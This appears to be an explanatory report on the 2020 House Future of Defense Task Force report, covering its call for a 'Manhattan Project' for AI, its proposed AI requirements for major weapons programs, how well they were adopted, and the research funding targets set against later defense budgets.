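# The 2020 Future of Defense Task Force report and its call for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence

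## What did the report recommend, and who wrote it?

In September 2020, eight members of the US House of Representatives published a report on how the American military should prepare for the next 30 to 50 years. They made up the Future of Defense Task Force, a temporary group inside the House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House's version of the annual defense policy law. They first recommended that the United States win a race in artificial intelligence (AI), with an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Their thirteen other recommendations covered a wide range of subjects, including supply chains, cyber defense, voluntary national service, alliances, science education and the legal authorization for the use of military force.

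*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a growing number of people in government and industry who want such a project. The Task Force was early in putting the idea into a congressional document, and its proposal was much narrower than the name suggests.

### The members and the people they heard

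Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, set up the Task Force in October 2019 to review US defense assets and capabilities and assess "the state of the national security innovation base" (House Armed Services Committee, 2019), roughly the companies, laboratories and universities that supply military technology. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who had served in Iraq with the Marines, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and Navy reservist, co-chaired it. The other members were Democrats Susan Davis of California, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and Republicans Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee, Paul Mitchell of Michigan and Michael Waltz of Florida.

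The task force was evenly split between the parties because the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2019) require the two parties' leaders to appoint equal numbers of members. The rules let a task force last three months, and three more if both leaders agree. Marine Corps Times' *Moulton, Banks helm new Future of Defense Task Force* (2019) reported a six-month charter. The members took longer than that to publish. Their letter to Smith and Thornberry is dated 23 September 2020, eleven months after the launch, although the report refers to a six-month investigation.

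The task force held two public hearings. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, appeared at the first, on 29 October 2019, with the former senator Jim Talent. Flournoy asked whether the price of one aircraft carrier might buy more security if spent on drones, electronic warfare, refueling and long-range strike weapons. The second hearing, on 5 February 2020, featured Raj Shah, who had run the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology; Eric Fanning, a former secretary of the Army who led the aerospace industry's trade association; and Chris Brose, chief strategy officer of Anduril, a young company that makes autonomous military systems. The members drew repeatedly on Brose's book *The Kill Chain*, including its argument that Pentagon purchasing rewards avoiding risk over developing technology quickly. Brose's employer stood to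 gain if the Pentagon bought more autonomous systems.

Another 24 people gave briefings. The most important for AI was Lieutenant General John Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Department of Defense had created the center to coordinate AI work across the services and speed its adoption, with help from universities and industry. Elsa Kania, a Georgetown University researcher who studies the Chinese military, and Michael Brown, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, also briefed the members. In February 2020, members visited technology companies and investors around San Francisco and Boston.

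Some of the material that persuaded Moulton and Banks is classified, so readers of the public report cannot check it. At a Hudson Institute event on 30 October 2020, recorded in Clark and Patt's *Transcript* (2020), Moulton said that most of the classified briefings had left him more alarmed. Banks thought that colleagues who saw the same material would quickly support more autonomy in the air, at sea and underwater.

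### A white paper without legal force

Under the committee's rules, "No task force shall have legislative jurisdiction." A task force may inquire into a subject and take testimony, but it cannot take charge of a bill. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) told readers to treat its report as a "white paper" and described it as "neither exhaustive nor conclusive".

So every proposal needed somebody else to act. Congress could write it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, or fund it through appropriations. The president could issue an executive order, and the Department of Defense could change its own practice, often under powers it already had. The co-chairs looked for these actions when they later reviewed their progress. *Moulton and Banks Release Future Defense Task Force Implementation*, from Seth Moulton's office, lists authorizing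 legislation, appropriations, executive orders and other policy actions.

Eric Lofgren, who writes the defense purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, doubted that the report would change much. In *Some problems with the Future of Defense Task Force report* (2020), he noted that the 2021 defense budget was already before Congress and the Pentagon was well into preparing the 2022 budget, so 2023 was the first year the report could plausibly shape. He added that the eight members could not persuade the rest of the House, least of all the appropriators. Congress was adding $2.4 billion for shipbuilding and $1.2 billion for F-35 fighters at the time, which is hard to reconcile with a turn away from older weapons.

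### The wording of Recommendation I

In the first sentence of Recommendation I, the members wrote that the United States "must undertake and win the artificial intelligence race", with the Manhattan Project "as a model". The findings two pages earlier name China as the opponent, but the recommendation itself does not.

The task force called for the United States to win the AI race "by leading in the invention and deployment of AI". Invention requires research, much of which happens in companies and universities, while deployment means getting working systems into use. The members set no test for leading in either, so a later reader can't tell whether the country won or lost.

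The same sentence adds a duty to establish "the standards for its public and private use", which covers how companies and civilian agencies use AI, not only the military. None of the measures under Recommendation I deals with these standards, but the members proposed a global treaty on the subject in Recommendation II.

The report then turns from the national race to habits inside the Department of Defense. It credits the department with spending more on AI and founding the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but finds that "cultural resistance to its wider adoption remains" and says Congress and the department must do more to overcome "these barriers". The report's chapter on AI offers no evidence of such resistance. The support comes from other chapters, where the members described a Pentagon that moves slowly, prefers large established suppliers and often leaves its existing legal powers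 unused for fear of failure.

Three measures follow:

- Every major defense acquisition program, meaning a weapons program whose expected cost passes a threshold set in law, would have to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received funding.
- Every new program of this size would have to be "AI-ready", a term the members left undefined, and fit into joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services in one network.
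- The Department of Defense would gain more authority and capacity to evaluate technologies that are already close to proven use, in order to reduce the risk and cost of major programs and get equipment into the field sooner.

All of these are purchasing rules. They might well speed up deployment, but none funds or organizes the invention of anything, and the last does not mention AI. Banks explained the choice at the Hudson event, arguing that purchasing was the one place where Congress could force the change, since the Pentagon had ignored many of the powers Congress had already granted it. Banks read out the requirement to evaluate an AI alternative as though it were the report's first recommendation, without mentioning the Manhattan Project, and suggested that this requirement might be the report's most significant proposal.

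### What the text leaves out

The Future of Defense Task Force report calls for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence, but it doesn't propose the kind of organization that phrase probably brings to mind. It includes no agency in charge, director with unusual powers, large budget, deadline or single thing to build.

The task force put no agency in charge of its proposed Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence and proposed no director or equivalent post. It addressed the recommendation to Congress and the Department of Defense jointly, and described the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's existing mandate without expanding it.

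The report's chapter on emerging technologies urges the country to "invest significantly in both offensive and defensive AI capabilities" but doesn't say how much to spend, although it does quote a 2021 budget request of $3.2 billion for hypersonic weapons research. The report's spending targets appear in other recommendations and cover research and new technology in general.

The report mentions China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the task force members set no such date for the United States.

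The missing technical goal matters most because the rest of a program would depend on it. The members described AI as technology that lets a computer "think, learn, and perform in the cognitive ways that humans operate", and listed possible military uses such as intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and autonomous vehicles. None of these is a single goal comparable to building the atomic bomb. Acquisition Talk argued that the Manhattan Project had essentially one technical objective, even if its scientists tried several routes to it, whereas military AI seemed likely to consist of many separate applications, each with its own data and algorithms. Lofgren wondered whether the nearest equivalent might be shared data and software tools that all of those applications could use.

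Lofgren estimated that the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, would cost perhaps $5 billion a year in modern money. Lofgren understood that some defense officials were preparing to propose an AI fund of around $200 million, about one twenty-fifth of that, because they thought anything above $1 billion was politically impossible.

The report makes the comparison in one opening phrase and never explains what it would require. The name "Manhattan Project" appears only two more times, and neither passage concerns AI. The executive summary mentions it alongside the space program as a breakthrough that came from government-funded research. The workforce chapter cites it as a program to which immigrants contributed, in support of a visa for skilled foreign workers. The co-chairs' prologue lists past American achievements, including the Marshall Plan, the polio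 vaccine and the Mercury and Apollo programs, but omits the Manhattan Project.

### The launch and the press

The Task Force released the report on 29 September 2020, and the co-chairs presented it the next day in an online event at the Brookings Institution. According to Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020), Moulton said the top recommendation was "literally to have a Manhattan Project-scale effort" on AI, rather than a small percentage increase in spending. He asked the audience not to think about it only in numbers, and argued that the government could pay for it by retiring obsolete weapons even if the defense budget stopped growing.

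Banks, by contrast, spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, but described the remedy as "far more attitudinal and far less structural". Nextgov's *Congressional Report Spotlights AI, Emerging Technologies as Future of National Security* quotes him at the same event saying the task was "a lot less about spending more money" and more about forcing the Pentagon to change its mindset. His view is difficult to reconcile with Moulton's, because an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project is almost by definition a matter of money and structure. The three measures fit Banks's account much better than Moulton's.

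Many reporters followed Moulton. GovCIO Media's *Defense Task Force Final Report Underscores Investment in AI* says the report recommends work on a "Manhattan Project" scale, but "scale" was Moulton's word at Brookings and is not in the recommendation. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for a 'revolution' to prepare Pentagon for the future* presented the national race as a push for the Department of Defense, though it also noted that the report was so far "mostly just a list of recommendations". A Military.com article, circulated as *Military Artificial Intelligence*, had a headline saying that Congress wanted a "Manhattan Project", though only eight of the House's 435 members had signed the report. A day after the release, IMI's *Militärische KI* (2020), a short notice from a German group critical of militarization, said the US Congress was demanding nothing less than a new Manhattan Project for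 military AI.

The New York Times article that Moulton's office reposted as *Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020) says the report cited the wartime drive to assemble the nation's best minds in nuclear physics. The report contains no such passage. The explanation is a sensible guess at what the Manhattan Project model might mean, but the members had not given it themselves.

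Other outlets stayed closer to the report's text. Medill National Security Zone's *Task force*, a student-reported story published with United Press International, quoted the key sentence in full. Defense News, in a summary carried by i360Gov's *Future Defense Task Force*, led with the scrapping of obsolete weapons and judged that the report "echoed the accepted wisdom". Moulton and Banks said much the same to their hosts at Hudson, where they claimed little novelty for the findings and took most pride in the agreement between the parties. Nextgov gave the plainest account of Recommendation I, describing it as a rule that major weapons programs must consider an AI or autonomous option before they get money, and did not mention the Manhattan Project.

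## How would the AI tests for major weapons programs have worked, and were they adopted?

Before the Pentagon commits to a new weapon, officials already compare several ways of meeting the military need. Recommendation I contained three measures that would have built on that process. When the co-chairs reviewed progress in 2022, they counted none of them as fully or nearly fully adopted, and later reforms of weapons buying used a different approach.

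### How the Pentagon approves a major weapons program

A weapons program counts as a major defense acquisition program if the secretary of defense designates it one or if its estimated cost exceeds either of two legal thresholds. In 2020 these were $300 million for research, development and testing and $1.8 billion for procurement, both in 1990 dollars. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, gives the equivalents in 2020 dollars as $525 million and $3.065 billion.

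Congress raised the spending thresholds in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* now sets them at $1 billion for research and $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects fewer programs to face the stricter requirements for major programs as a result, so the Task Force's rules would cover fewer weapons today than in 2020.

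Officials first decide that a military need may require new equipment. They then carry out an analysis of alternatives, a study that compares the cost, performance and risk of different solutions. To replace an aging reconnaissance aircraft, for example, they might compare a new crewed aircraft, a drone, a satellite and an upgrade of the existing fleet. The Defense Acquisition University places this study in the first phase of a program, before a decision called Milestone A.

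After Milestone A, engineers reduce the technical risk. According to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, this work may include prototypes and preliminary designs. Full engineering development begins after Milestone B, and production begins after Milestone C. At each milestone, a senior official can approve the program, send it back or stop it. Depending on the program, that official may be the Pentagon's top acquisition executive, the acquisition chief of a military service or the head of a military department.

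The Department of Defense had just rewritten these rules when the Task Force reported. *DoD Instruction 5000.85 Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) took effect on 6 August 2020, less than two months before the report, and the department issued a separate instruction on the analysis of alternatives the same week. The department could have written an AI comparison into that second instruction without waiting for a new law.

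Many purchases never go through this process. The Department of Defense has five other buying pathways, including one for urgent needs and one for software. The legal definition of a major program excludes projects on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathway, whatever their cost, and since December 2025 it has also excluded programs on the software pathway. Both pathways are natural routes for buying AI. It made sense for the Task Force to aim its rules at slow, expensive programs, where AI was least likely to be adopted without a requirement, but a service could have avoided the rules by choosing a faster pathway.

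### A comparison with an AI alternative

The analysis of alternatives is the obvious place for the AI comparison. A service would include an AI or autonomous option among the alternatives it studies and present the results before Milestone A.

The members asked for the comparison "prior to funding", but the Pentagon spends money on a program from the beginning, including on the studies themselves, and Congress provides more each year. The members might have meant before Milestone A, before the larger commitment at Milestone B, or before each annual budget. They also wrote "every" program, whereas the AI-ready standard covers only "new" ones. Read literally, this would include weapons already in production, for which officials finished the analysis of alternatives years ago.

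A service would have to make the comparison but could still choose the conventional weapon. The members set no standard for how serious the AI option had to be, and they did not require the service to explain rejecting it or to send the study to Congress.

They also did not specify who would check compliance, and without an outside check the services would be judging their own. The official in charge of Milestone A could refuse to approve a program that lacked the comparison. The Pentagon's cost assessment office, which guides these studies for the largest programs, could send back a weak study. Congress could withhold money, although its committees would need to see the study first.

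### AI-ready weapons on a shared network

The AI-ready standard is harder to apply because the members never defined the term. It could mean that a weapon has enough spare computing and electrical power to run AI software later, that its sensors store data in a form engineers can use to train AI models, or that the military can update the software without going back to the manufacturer. Reviewers could check the computing power in a preliminary design, but the right to update software depends on the contract. A program manager could satisfy one definition and fail the others.

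The same measure would have required new weapons to fit into "existing and planned" joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) networks. The Future of Defense Task Force explained why in its chapter on how the military fights, arguing that future victories would depend less on the quality of individual weapons than on how well many systems work together. It cited Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's advanced research agency in which cheap uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles would find targets and report them to a commander, who could immediately order another part of the system to strike. A weapon that can't exchange data with the others is much less useful in that kind of war.

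Engineers can test a weapon against an existing network but can only guess at the requirements of one still being planned. The measure would have needed a published technical standard and someone to keep it current over the decades a major weapon stays in service.

### More power to evaluate mature technology

The last measure covers items with a high technology readiness level. The scale runs from 1, for a basic scientific principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. The best time to evaluate these items would be between Milestones A and B, when engineers build and test prototypes. The members asked for more authority but did not say which legal powers the department lacked.

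Testimony from the task force's first hearing suggests that the main obstacle was funding, not evaluation. In the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Theories of Victory* (2020), Michèle Flournoy described a company that made AI-enabled quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. It had won the military's prototype contests in fiscal 2019, and a service planned to give it a continuing budget line in 2021. The company needed $10 million to $20 million to survive the year in between, but the Pentagon had no suitable type of funding to offer. Flournoy thought that scouting and prototyping were working, but that companies lacked funding between the prototype and the permanent program.

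Jim Talent, the other witness, told the members that breakthroughs require bets on unproven technology, and that if every experiment had succeeded after five or ten years, the Pentagon was probably not experimenting enough. A measure confined to mature technology does not encourage such bets.

### The aircraft carrier as a test case

The Task Force's report repeated Flournoy's question of whether the money for one aircraft carrier would be better spent on drones and other equipment. This question is a useful test of the three measures. A carrier costs more than $10 billion, which is well above both thresholds.

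At the hearing, Flournoy described this as finding the "knee in the curve". The first few carriers add a great deal to the Navy's power, and each additional one adds less. At some point, the money for another carrier would be better spent on making the existing fleet harder to sink, extending its range and connecting it to other forces. Flournoy wanted the secretary of defense to ask every service this question about its major programs, including tanks and fighter aircraft.

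The AI comparison would address only part of that question. An analysis of alternatives helps the Navy decide what kind of ship to build, and the Navy had settled the design of its current carriers long before 2020. The Pentagon and Congress decide how many carriers to buy when they set the budget. The measure would apply to that decision only if "prior to funding" meant before each new purchase.

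Even then, the Navy could choose an alternative that was certain to compare poorly. It might compare the carrier with a large autonomous ship that could not launch fighter aircraft, record that the ship fell short, and order the carrier. The measure as written would not require the Navy to study Flournoy's alternative, which was a mix of equipment, some of it crewed and much of it without AI.

The AI-ready standard covers only new programs, so it would not affect another carrier of an existing design. A new class of carrier would have to connect to the joint network and be ready for AI. These requirements would make it a better ship but would not address whether the Navy needed it. Flournoy also wanted to connect weapons to a shared network, but mainly those already in service.

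Wider evaluation powers might help more. Officials could test the drones and jamming equipment first and give the Navy better evidence about what its money would buy. They still could not move the money, because that would require a secretary to cut the carrier and Congress to accept the cut.

### Objections to the measures

The AI comparison might become a formality, since the carrier example shows how easily a service could meet the requirement without taking it seriously. In a post on Acquisition Talk on 2 November 2020, Eric Lofgren raised a similar concern about the Task Force's proposed study of older weapons. He noted that the study had no target, such as moving a fixed sum to new technology by a certain budget, and predicted that the Pentagon would do too little or produce more "innovation theater".

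The best reply is that even a weak comparison leaves a record. If a service had to write down why it rejected an autonomous aircraft, a secretary or a committee could challenge its assumptions. They would need to see the study to do that, so a requirement to send it to Congress would have made the measure considerably stronger.

The comparison would also add a step to a system that the members wanted to simplify. In Recommendation XIII, they called for less onerous regulations and a purchasing process that works more like software development. In a later paper, the office of Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who went on to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, made the broader argument against procedure. It contrasted wartime projects that skipped the usual paperwork, such as mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan, with troubled programs that followed the peacetime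 process, such as the DDG-1000 destroyer.

These examples don't prove that procedure caused the failures, since wartime projects also had urgent political support and a clear need. The extra work would be small for a new program, because officials have to compare alternatives anyway. The objection is much stronger for programs already in production, which would have to reopen a finished study.

A deeper objection is that the members picked a solution before identifying the problem. A military service should begin with a task, such as finding submarines, and then ask what performs it best. Flournoy and Talent both urged the Pentagon to decide how it would fight before choosing equipment. When Representatives Mitchell and Waltz asked which weapons to give up, Flournoy named none. In a written answer to Waltz, she said the Pentagon should first develop and test its plans for future operations.

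But Flournoy also described a case that partly supports the members. The Navy wanted a few uncrewed undersea vehicles to learn how to use them, but some committees in Congress refused to fund them until the Navy had worked out how it would use them. Officials who have never tried a technology may not think to consider it, and a rule requiring them to do so could correct for that. The rule is easiest to defend as a temporary measure, for as long as the services overlook AI out of habit.

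Lofgren suggested that a Manhattan Project for AI would fund "AI-native" weapons, designed around AI from the start, rather than help existing programs "sprinkle" AI onto what they already had. The comparison could lead a service to choose an AI-native weapon if the service took the alternative seriously. The AI-ready standard is closer to sprinkling, because it accepts a conventional weapon with room to add AI later.

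### How the co-chairs graded their own proposals

Moulton and Banks published their implementation report on 15 March 2022. They divided the 14 recommendations into 55 smaller ones and graded each on a five-step scale, adapted from one used by a congressional commission on cybersecurity. "Full" meant that a law, executive order or other action had completely put the proposal into effect, while "Starting" meant only that there was "significant effort to begin" doing so.

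They counted 14 proposals as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and 7 as stalled or blocked. None of the three AI measures was among the 14, although the members had listed them under their first recommendation.

The co-chairs graded the AI comparison "Starting Implementation". They cited section 246 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, which required a report on integrating autonomy into major weapon systems, as a sign of continued interest in Congress. A report on autonomy across the department might encourage its use, but it does not require any program to study an AI alternative, so "No Implementation" would have been easier to defend under the co-chairs' own definitions.

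They did give that grade to the AI-ready standard. They wrote that Congress "fully expects" the Pentagon to make major programs compatible with AI and JADC2, but found no proposal in Congress to require it.

The co-chairs rated the proposal for wider evaluation powers "Partial Implementation" because section 836 of the same law required the Pentagon to recruit software specialists for its purchasing staff. New staff could improve the department's ability to judge technology, but the section gave it no new authority to evaluate it. The co-chairs conceded that slow and outdated processes still hindered the department. Elsewhere in the report they praised section 834, a pilot program to speed up the purchase of innovative technology, which seems closer to the proposal's purpose.

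The Future of Defense Task Force (2022) assessed its own work, and some of the higher grades look generous too. The co-chairs graded a proposal to strengthen and expand a supply chain task force at the Department of Homeland Security as "Full Implementation" because the government had extended that group by six months. The overall tally is therefore better evidence that Congress and the Pentagon were active than that rules changed what they did.

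There was more progress on the carrier question under Recommendation IV, which concerns older weapons. Section 146 of the 2022 law required the Pentagon to assess whether its major weapons could meet future threats. It also required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to verify the findings. The co-chairs graded this "Near Full Implementation" but warned that the study would matter only if the Pentagon then retired outdated weapons and reinvested the money.

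### Later rules on buying AI

No later defense law or Pentagon directive appears to have required every major program to evaluate an AI alternative. The January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, one of the Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Task Force instead wanted to scrutinize programs that ignored autonomy.

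The Task Force's measure needed both kinds of scrutiny, because officials can't compare an AI weapon fairly with a conventional one unless they know how to test it. In 2023, three years after the Task Force proposed making AI a standard option, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. *Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, calls the Biden administration's rules for managing AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further. The institute is especially concerned about harm to civilians, which the Task Force did not mention in any of its three measures.

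The Pentagon kept JADC2 and later added "Combined" to the name to reflect the inclusion of allies. In February 2024, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first working version was ready. The Government Accountability Office reported in April 2025 that the department still lacked a framework to guide its investments in the project and track progress. Without such a framework, a rule requiring new weapons to fit the planned network would have been hard to enforce.

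Congress made much larger changes in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* calls the existing system "broken and too slow, rigid, and bureaucratic" and says that new equipment can take more than a decade to arrive. Lawmakers responded mainly by removing steps. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* promises to prioritize commercial products, which is closer to the Task Force's third measure than to the other two. Lofgren, the 2020 critic, had by then worked for that committee as a professional staff member, a job he described on the podcast Building the Base.

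The new law also replaces officials who oversee individual programs with portfolio acquisition executives, who manage groups of related programs and whose duties include bringing in emerging technology. This could help the Pentagon address Flournoy's question, because one official can weigh another large weapon against drones or electronic warfare equipment. The benefit depends on how the department groups programs. If carriers and long-range missiles belong to different executives, the secretary still has to make that tradeoff.

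Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, says that the act overhauls how the Pentagon sets requirements and manages major systems throughout their lives. An AI comparison would have belonged in that part of the process. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that some provisions need new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer.

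The Pentagon's strongest push for AI came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the department on 9 January 2026 to become an "AI-first warfighting force". His order set seven priority projects, widened access to military data and imposed a 30-day deadline for keeping up with new AI models. The Task Force had instead wanted every major weapons program to consider using AI.

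## How much research money did the report ask for, and did it follow?

The Task Force set no sum for AI. Its spending targets, in Recommendations VII and VIII, were for research and new technology in general, so the Pentagon could have met them all by spending the money on other technology, such as jet engines and radar.

Raj Shah, the former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the task force in *Testimony of Mr. Raj M. Shah* (2020) that the Department of Defense spent less than $500 million a year with start-ups backed by venture capital and less than $1 billion on "true AI research". The members repeated the start-up figure in their report but left out the AI figure. Shah also wanted a tenfold funding increase for a group of offices that included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The members adopted the increase but did not name the center in their list of offices.

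### The targets

Recommendation VII would commit the United States to spending at least one percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on "basic government-supported research and development". This is a national target, and civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health would probably spend much of the money.

Under the same recommendation, the Pentagon would raise its spending on science and technology to 3.4 percent of the defense budget. The figure came from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. In defense budgets, "science and technology" covers basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, which includes building and testing experimental hardware. It excludes the later, much more expensive development of a particular weapon.

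Each military service would also have to spend at least one percent of its budget on "the integration of new technologies". The members did not say what counts as integration.

Recommendation VIII calls for the tenfold increase and lists the Defense Innovation Unit, AFWERX, Army Futures Command and "others" that connect innovative companies with the military. The Defense Innovation Unit, which pays companies to build prototypes, dates from 2015, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Beck, a later director of the unit, told Congress that it had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion since it began, over 91 percent of them to companies outside the traditional defense industry. AFWERX does similar work for the Air Force. Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernization, is far larger, so multiplying its budget by ten would be a much bigger step.

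### What the targets came to in dollars

American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so one percent was about $210 billion. The federal government spent roughly $160 billion that year on all research and development, including a little over $40 billion on basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a specific product in mind. Meeting the target would require increasing spending by about a third if it covers all federal research and development, or about fivefold if it covers only basic research.

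The members probably meant something closer to the broader total. Shah had asked for all federal research and development to reach 1.1 percent of GDP, which he described at the hearing as its historical level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD needs to invest heavier in emerging tech to attract new companies*. The task force also used "basic" loosely elsewhere, giving the Pentagon's whole science and technology account as an example of basic research. But taken literally, the recommendation would require nearly $170 billion more every year.

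The 3.4 percent target is easier to convert to dollars. In their 2022 implementation report, the co-chairs of the Future of Defense Task Force put science and technology funding for fiscal 2020 at $14.63 billion, or 2.07 percent of the defense budget. That implies a total budget of about $707 billion, so meeting the target would have taken about $24 billion a year, $9.4 billion more than the 2020 funding.

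The Army, the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force each had a budget of very roughly $200 billion, so one percent would be around $2 billion per department. The tenfold increase would have cost much less, at least for the smaller offices. It would have come to about $445 million a year for the Defense Innovation Unit and AFWERX together, less than a tenth of one percent of the defense budget.

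| Target | Required in 2020 | Actual in 2020 | Co-chairs' grade in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP, if it means all federal research | about $210 billion | about $160 billion | none |
| 1% of GDP, if it means basic research only | about $210 billion | a little over $40 billion | none |
| 3.4% of the defense budget for science and technology | $24.0 billion | $14.6 billion | Partial |
| 1% of service budgets for integrating new technology | about $6 billion | no separate figure | Near Full |
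| Ten times the money for the Defense Innovation Unit | $293 million | $29.3 million | Partial |
| Ten times the money for AFWERX | $201 million | $20.1 million | Partial |

### The co-chairs' grades

The co-chairs graded only the detailed proposals under each recommendation, so they did not grade the GDP target, which is in the main text of Recommendation VII. Science and technology funding had reached 2.23 percent of the defense budget by fiscal 2022. At that rate of increase, it would reach 3.4 percent around 2036.

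The "Near Full" grade for integrating new technology is hard to accept. The co-chairs based it on the Pentagon's request of about $112 billion for research, development and testing of every kind, including $28.8 billion for the Air Force. By that measure, the services were already spending many times more than one percent before the Task Force met. The co-chairs also cited no law requiring the services to spend anything on integration.

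The grade for the tenfold increase was also generous. Between fiscal 2020 and 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit's funding rose from $29.3 million to $31.8 million, while AFWERX's fell from $20.1 million to $14.7 million. A proposal to agree on research spending targets with allies also received "Partial Implementation", although the co-chairs conceded that no such targets had been discussed.

Two "Full" grades were better justified. The task force had asked for more money for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and for defense laboratories and universities. Congress authorized $4.56 billion for DARPA in fiscal 2022, up from $3.57 billion two years earlier, and increased university and education funding. It also authorized $75 million for a successor to the Rapid Innovation Fund, which had paid for technologies nearly ready for use.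 Neither proposal had set an amount, so both were much easier to satisfy.

### Was American research falling behind?

The task force cited a long decline in the American share of the world's research and development spending. The Pentagon's share fell from 36 percent in 1960 to less than 4 percent in 2016, and the share for the United States as a whole, including companies, fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2017.

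The Pentagon's share would have fallen even if its spending had stayed constant while everyone else's grew, so these figures do not show that anyone cut research. The members wrote that defense science and technology funding had "barely kept pace with inflation", which fits that explanation fairly well. Starting in 1960 also exaggerates the decline, because Europe and Japan were still recovering from the Second World War and China was very poor.

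The growth of other American research, much of it in private companies, did more to shrink the Pentagon's share of world research than foreign competition did. In 1960 the Pentagon paid for about half of American research (36 of the 69 percent of world research that was American). By 2016 it paid for no more than about a seventh (4 of 28 percent). Its share of American research therefore fell by a factor of more than three and a half, while the American share of world research fell by a factor of about two and a half.

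The decline still matters, because when the Pentagon funded over a third of the world's research, it could steer technology in a way it cannot now that it funds less than 4 percent. But this mainly supports Recommendation VIII, which would help the Pentagon buy from companies. The members argued for public research on the grounds that companies prefer work that pays off soon and that some military technology has no civilian market. They cited a Government Accountability Office finding that defense contractors had put only 40 percent of their independent research money into Pentagon priorities such as AI and autonomy.

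The figures on China are stronger evidence of competition because they measure spending rather than shares. China's research and development spending rose from roughly $200 billion in 2010 to nearly $500 billion in 2017. The United States still spent more, but the task force members expected China to overtake it by 2030 if the trend continued. These totals include civilian research, so they are a poor measure of how much either country was spending on military AI.

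### Paying for research by retiring older weapons

The members expected the pandemic to squeeze federal budgets, so they looked for money inside the defense budget. A 2020 CNAS paper by Michèle Flournoy and Gabrielle Chefitz, which the members cited, made a similar forecast. The members planned to find savings in legacy systems, older weapons that are still in service and cost money to keep. They wrote that these would make up 70 percent of the military's systems in 2030 under current plans.

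Under Recommendation IV, outside analysts would study which older weapons could survive future threats. A panel from Congress, the Pentagon and industry would then recommend what to retire, replace or upgrade. Industry would have a say in these recommendations even though it earns money from maintaining older weapons. The report did not estimate the savings or reserve them for research.

The usual objection is that Congress protects these weapons because they support jobs and bases in members' districts. Congress had repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft from the 1970s. After the February 2020 hearing, Banks told reporters that he and his fellow co-chair would have to address "legacy systems, sacred cows", according to C4ISRNET's *Defense innovation experts to Congress* (2020). At the hearing, Eric Fanning, whose trade association represented the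 large manufacturers, warned that "the antibodies come out" when officials choose programs to displace.

Congress would have struggled to fund the targets this way even if it had been willing. Canceling an aircraft carrier, which costs more than $10 billion, would close the gap in defense science and technology funding for only about one year. The GDP target would be even harder to meet, because much of that money would go to civilian agencies that the armed services committees don't control.

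The forecast of tight budgets was wrong. The defense budget grew from about $707 billion in fiscal 2020 to $1.009 trillion in fiscal 2026, so Congress could pay for new technology without giving up as much of the old. The Pentagon still asked to reduce or end funding for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and the E-7A radar plane in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The E-7A is not really a legacy system, since the Air Force had planned to buy it to replace an older aircraft.

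### What the AI commission asked for

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, did recommend specific funding amounts for AI. In its final report of March 2021, five months after the Task Force's, it urged the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. It also urged the government to double civilian AI research funding every year until that funding reached $32 billion in 2026.

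These sums total $40 billion a year. The defense portion was at least eight times what Shah thought the Pentagon was spending on true AI research in 2020. The commission also endorsed the 3.4 percent target for defense science and technology, but it treated AI as a separate need with its own amounts and deadlines.

### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon has not reached 3.4 percent. Three lines in *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, add up to $18.7 billion for science and technology in fiscal 2025 and $27.8 billion in fiscal 2026. The department requested $25.7 billion for fiscal 2027. Those amounts are 2.2, 2.8 and 1.8 percent of the budget totals in the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

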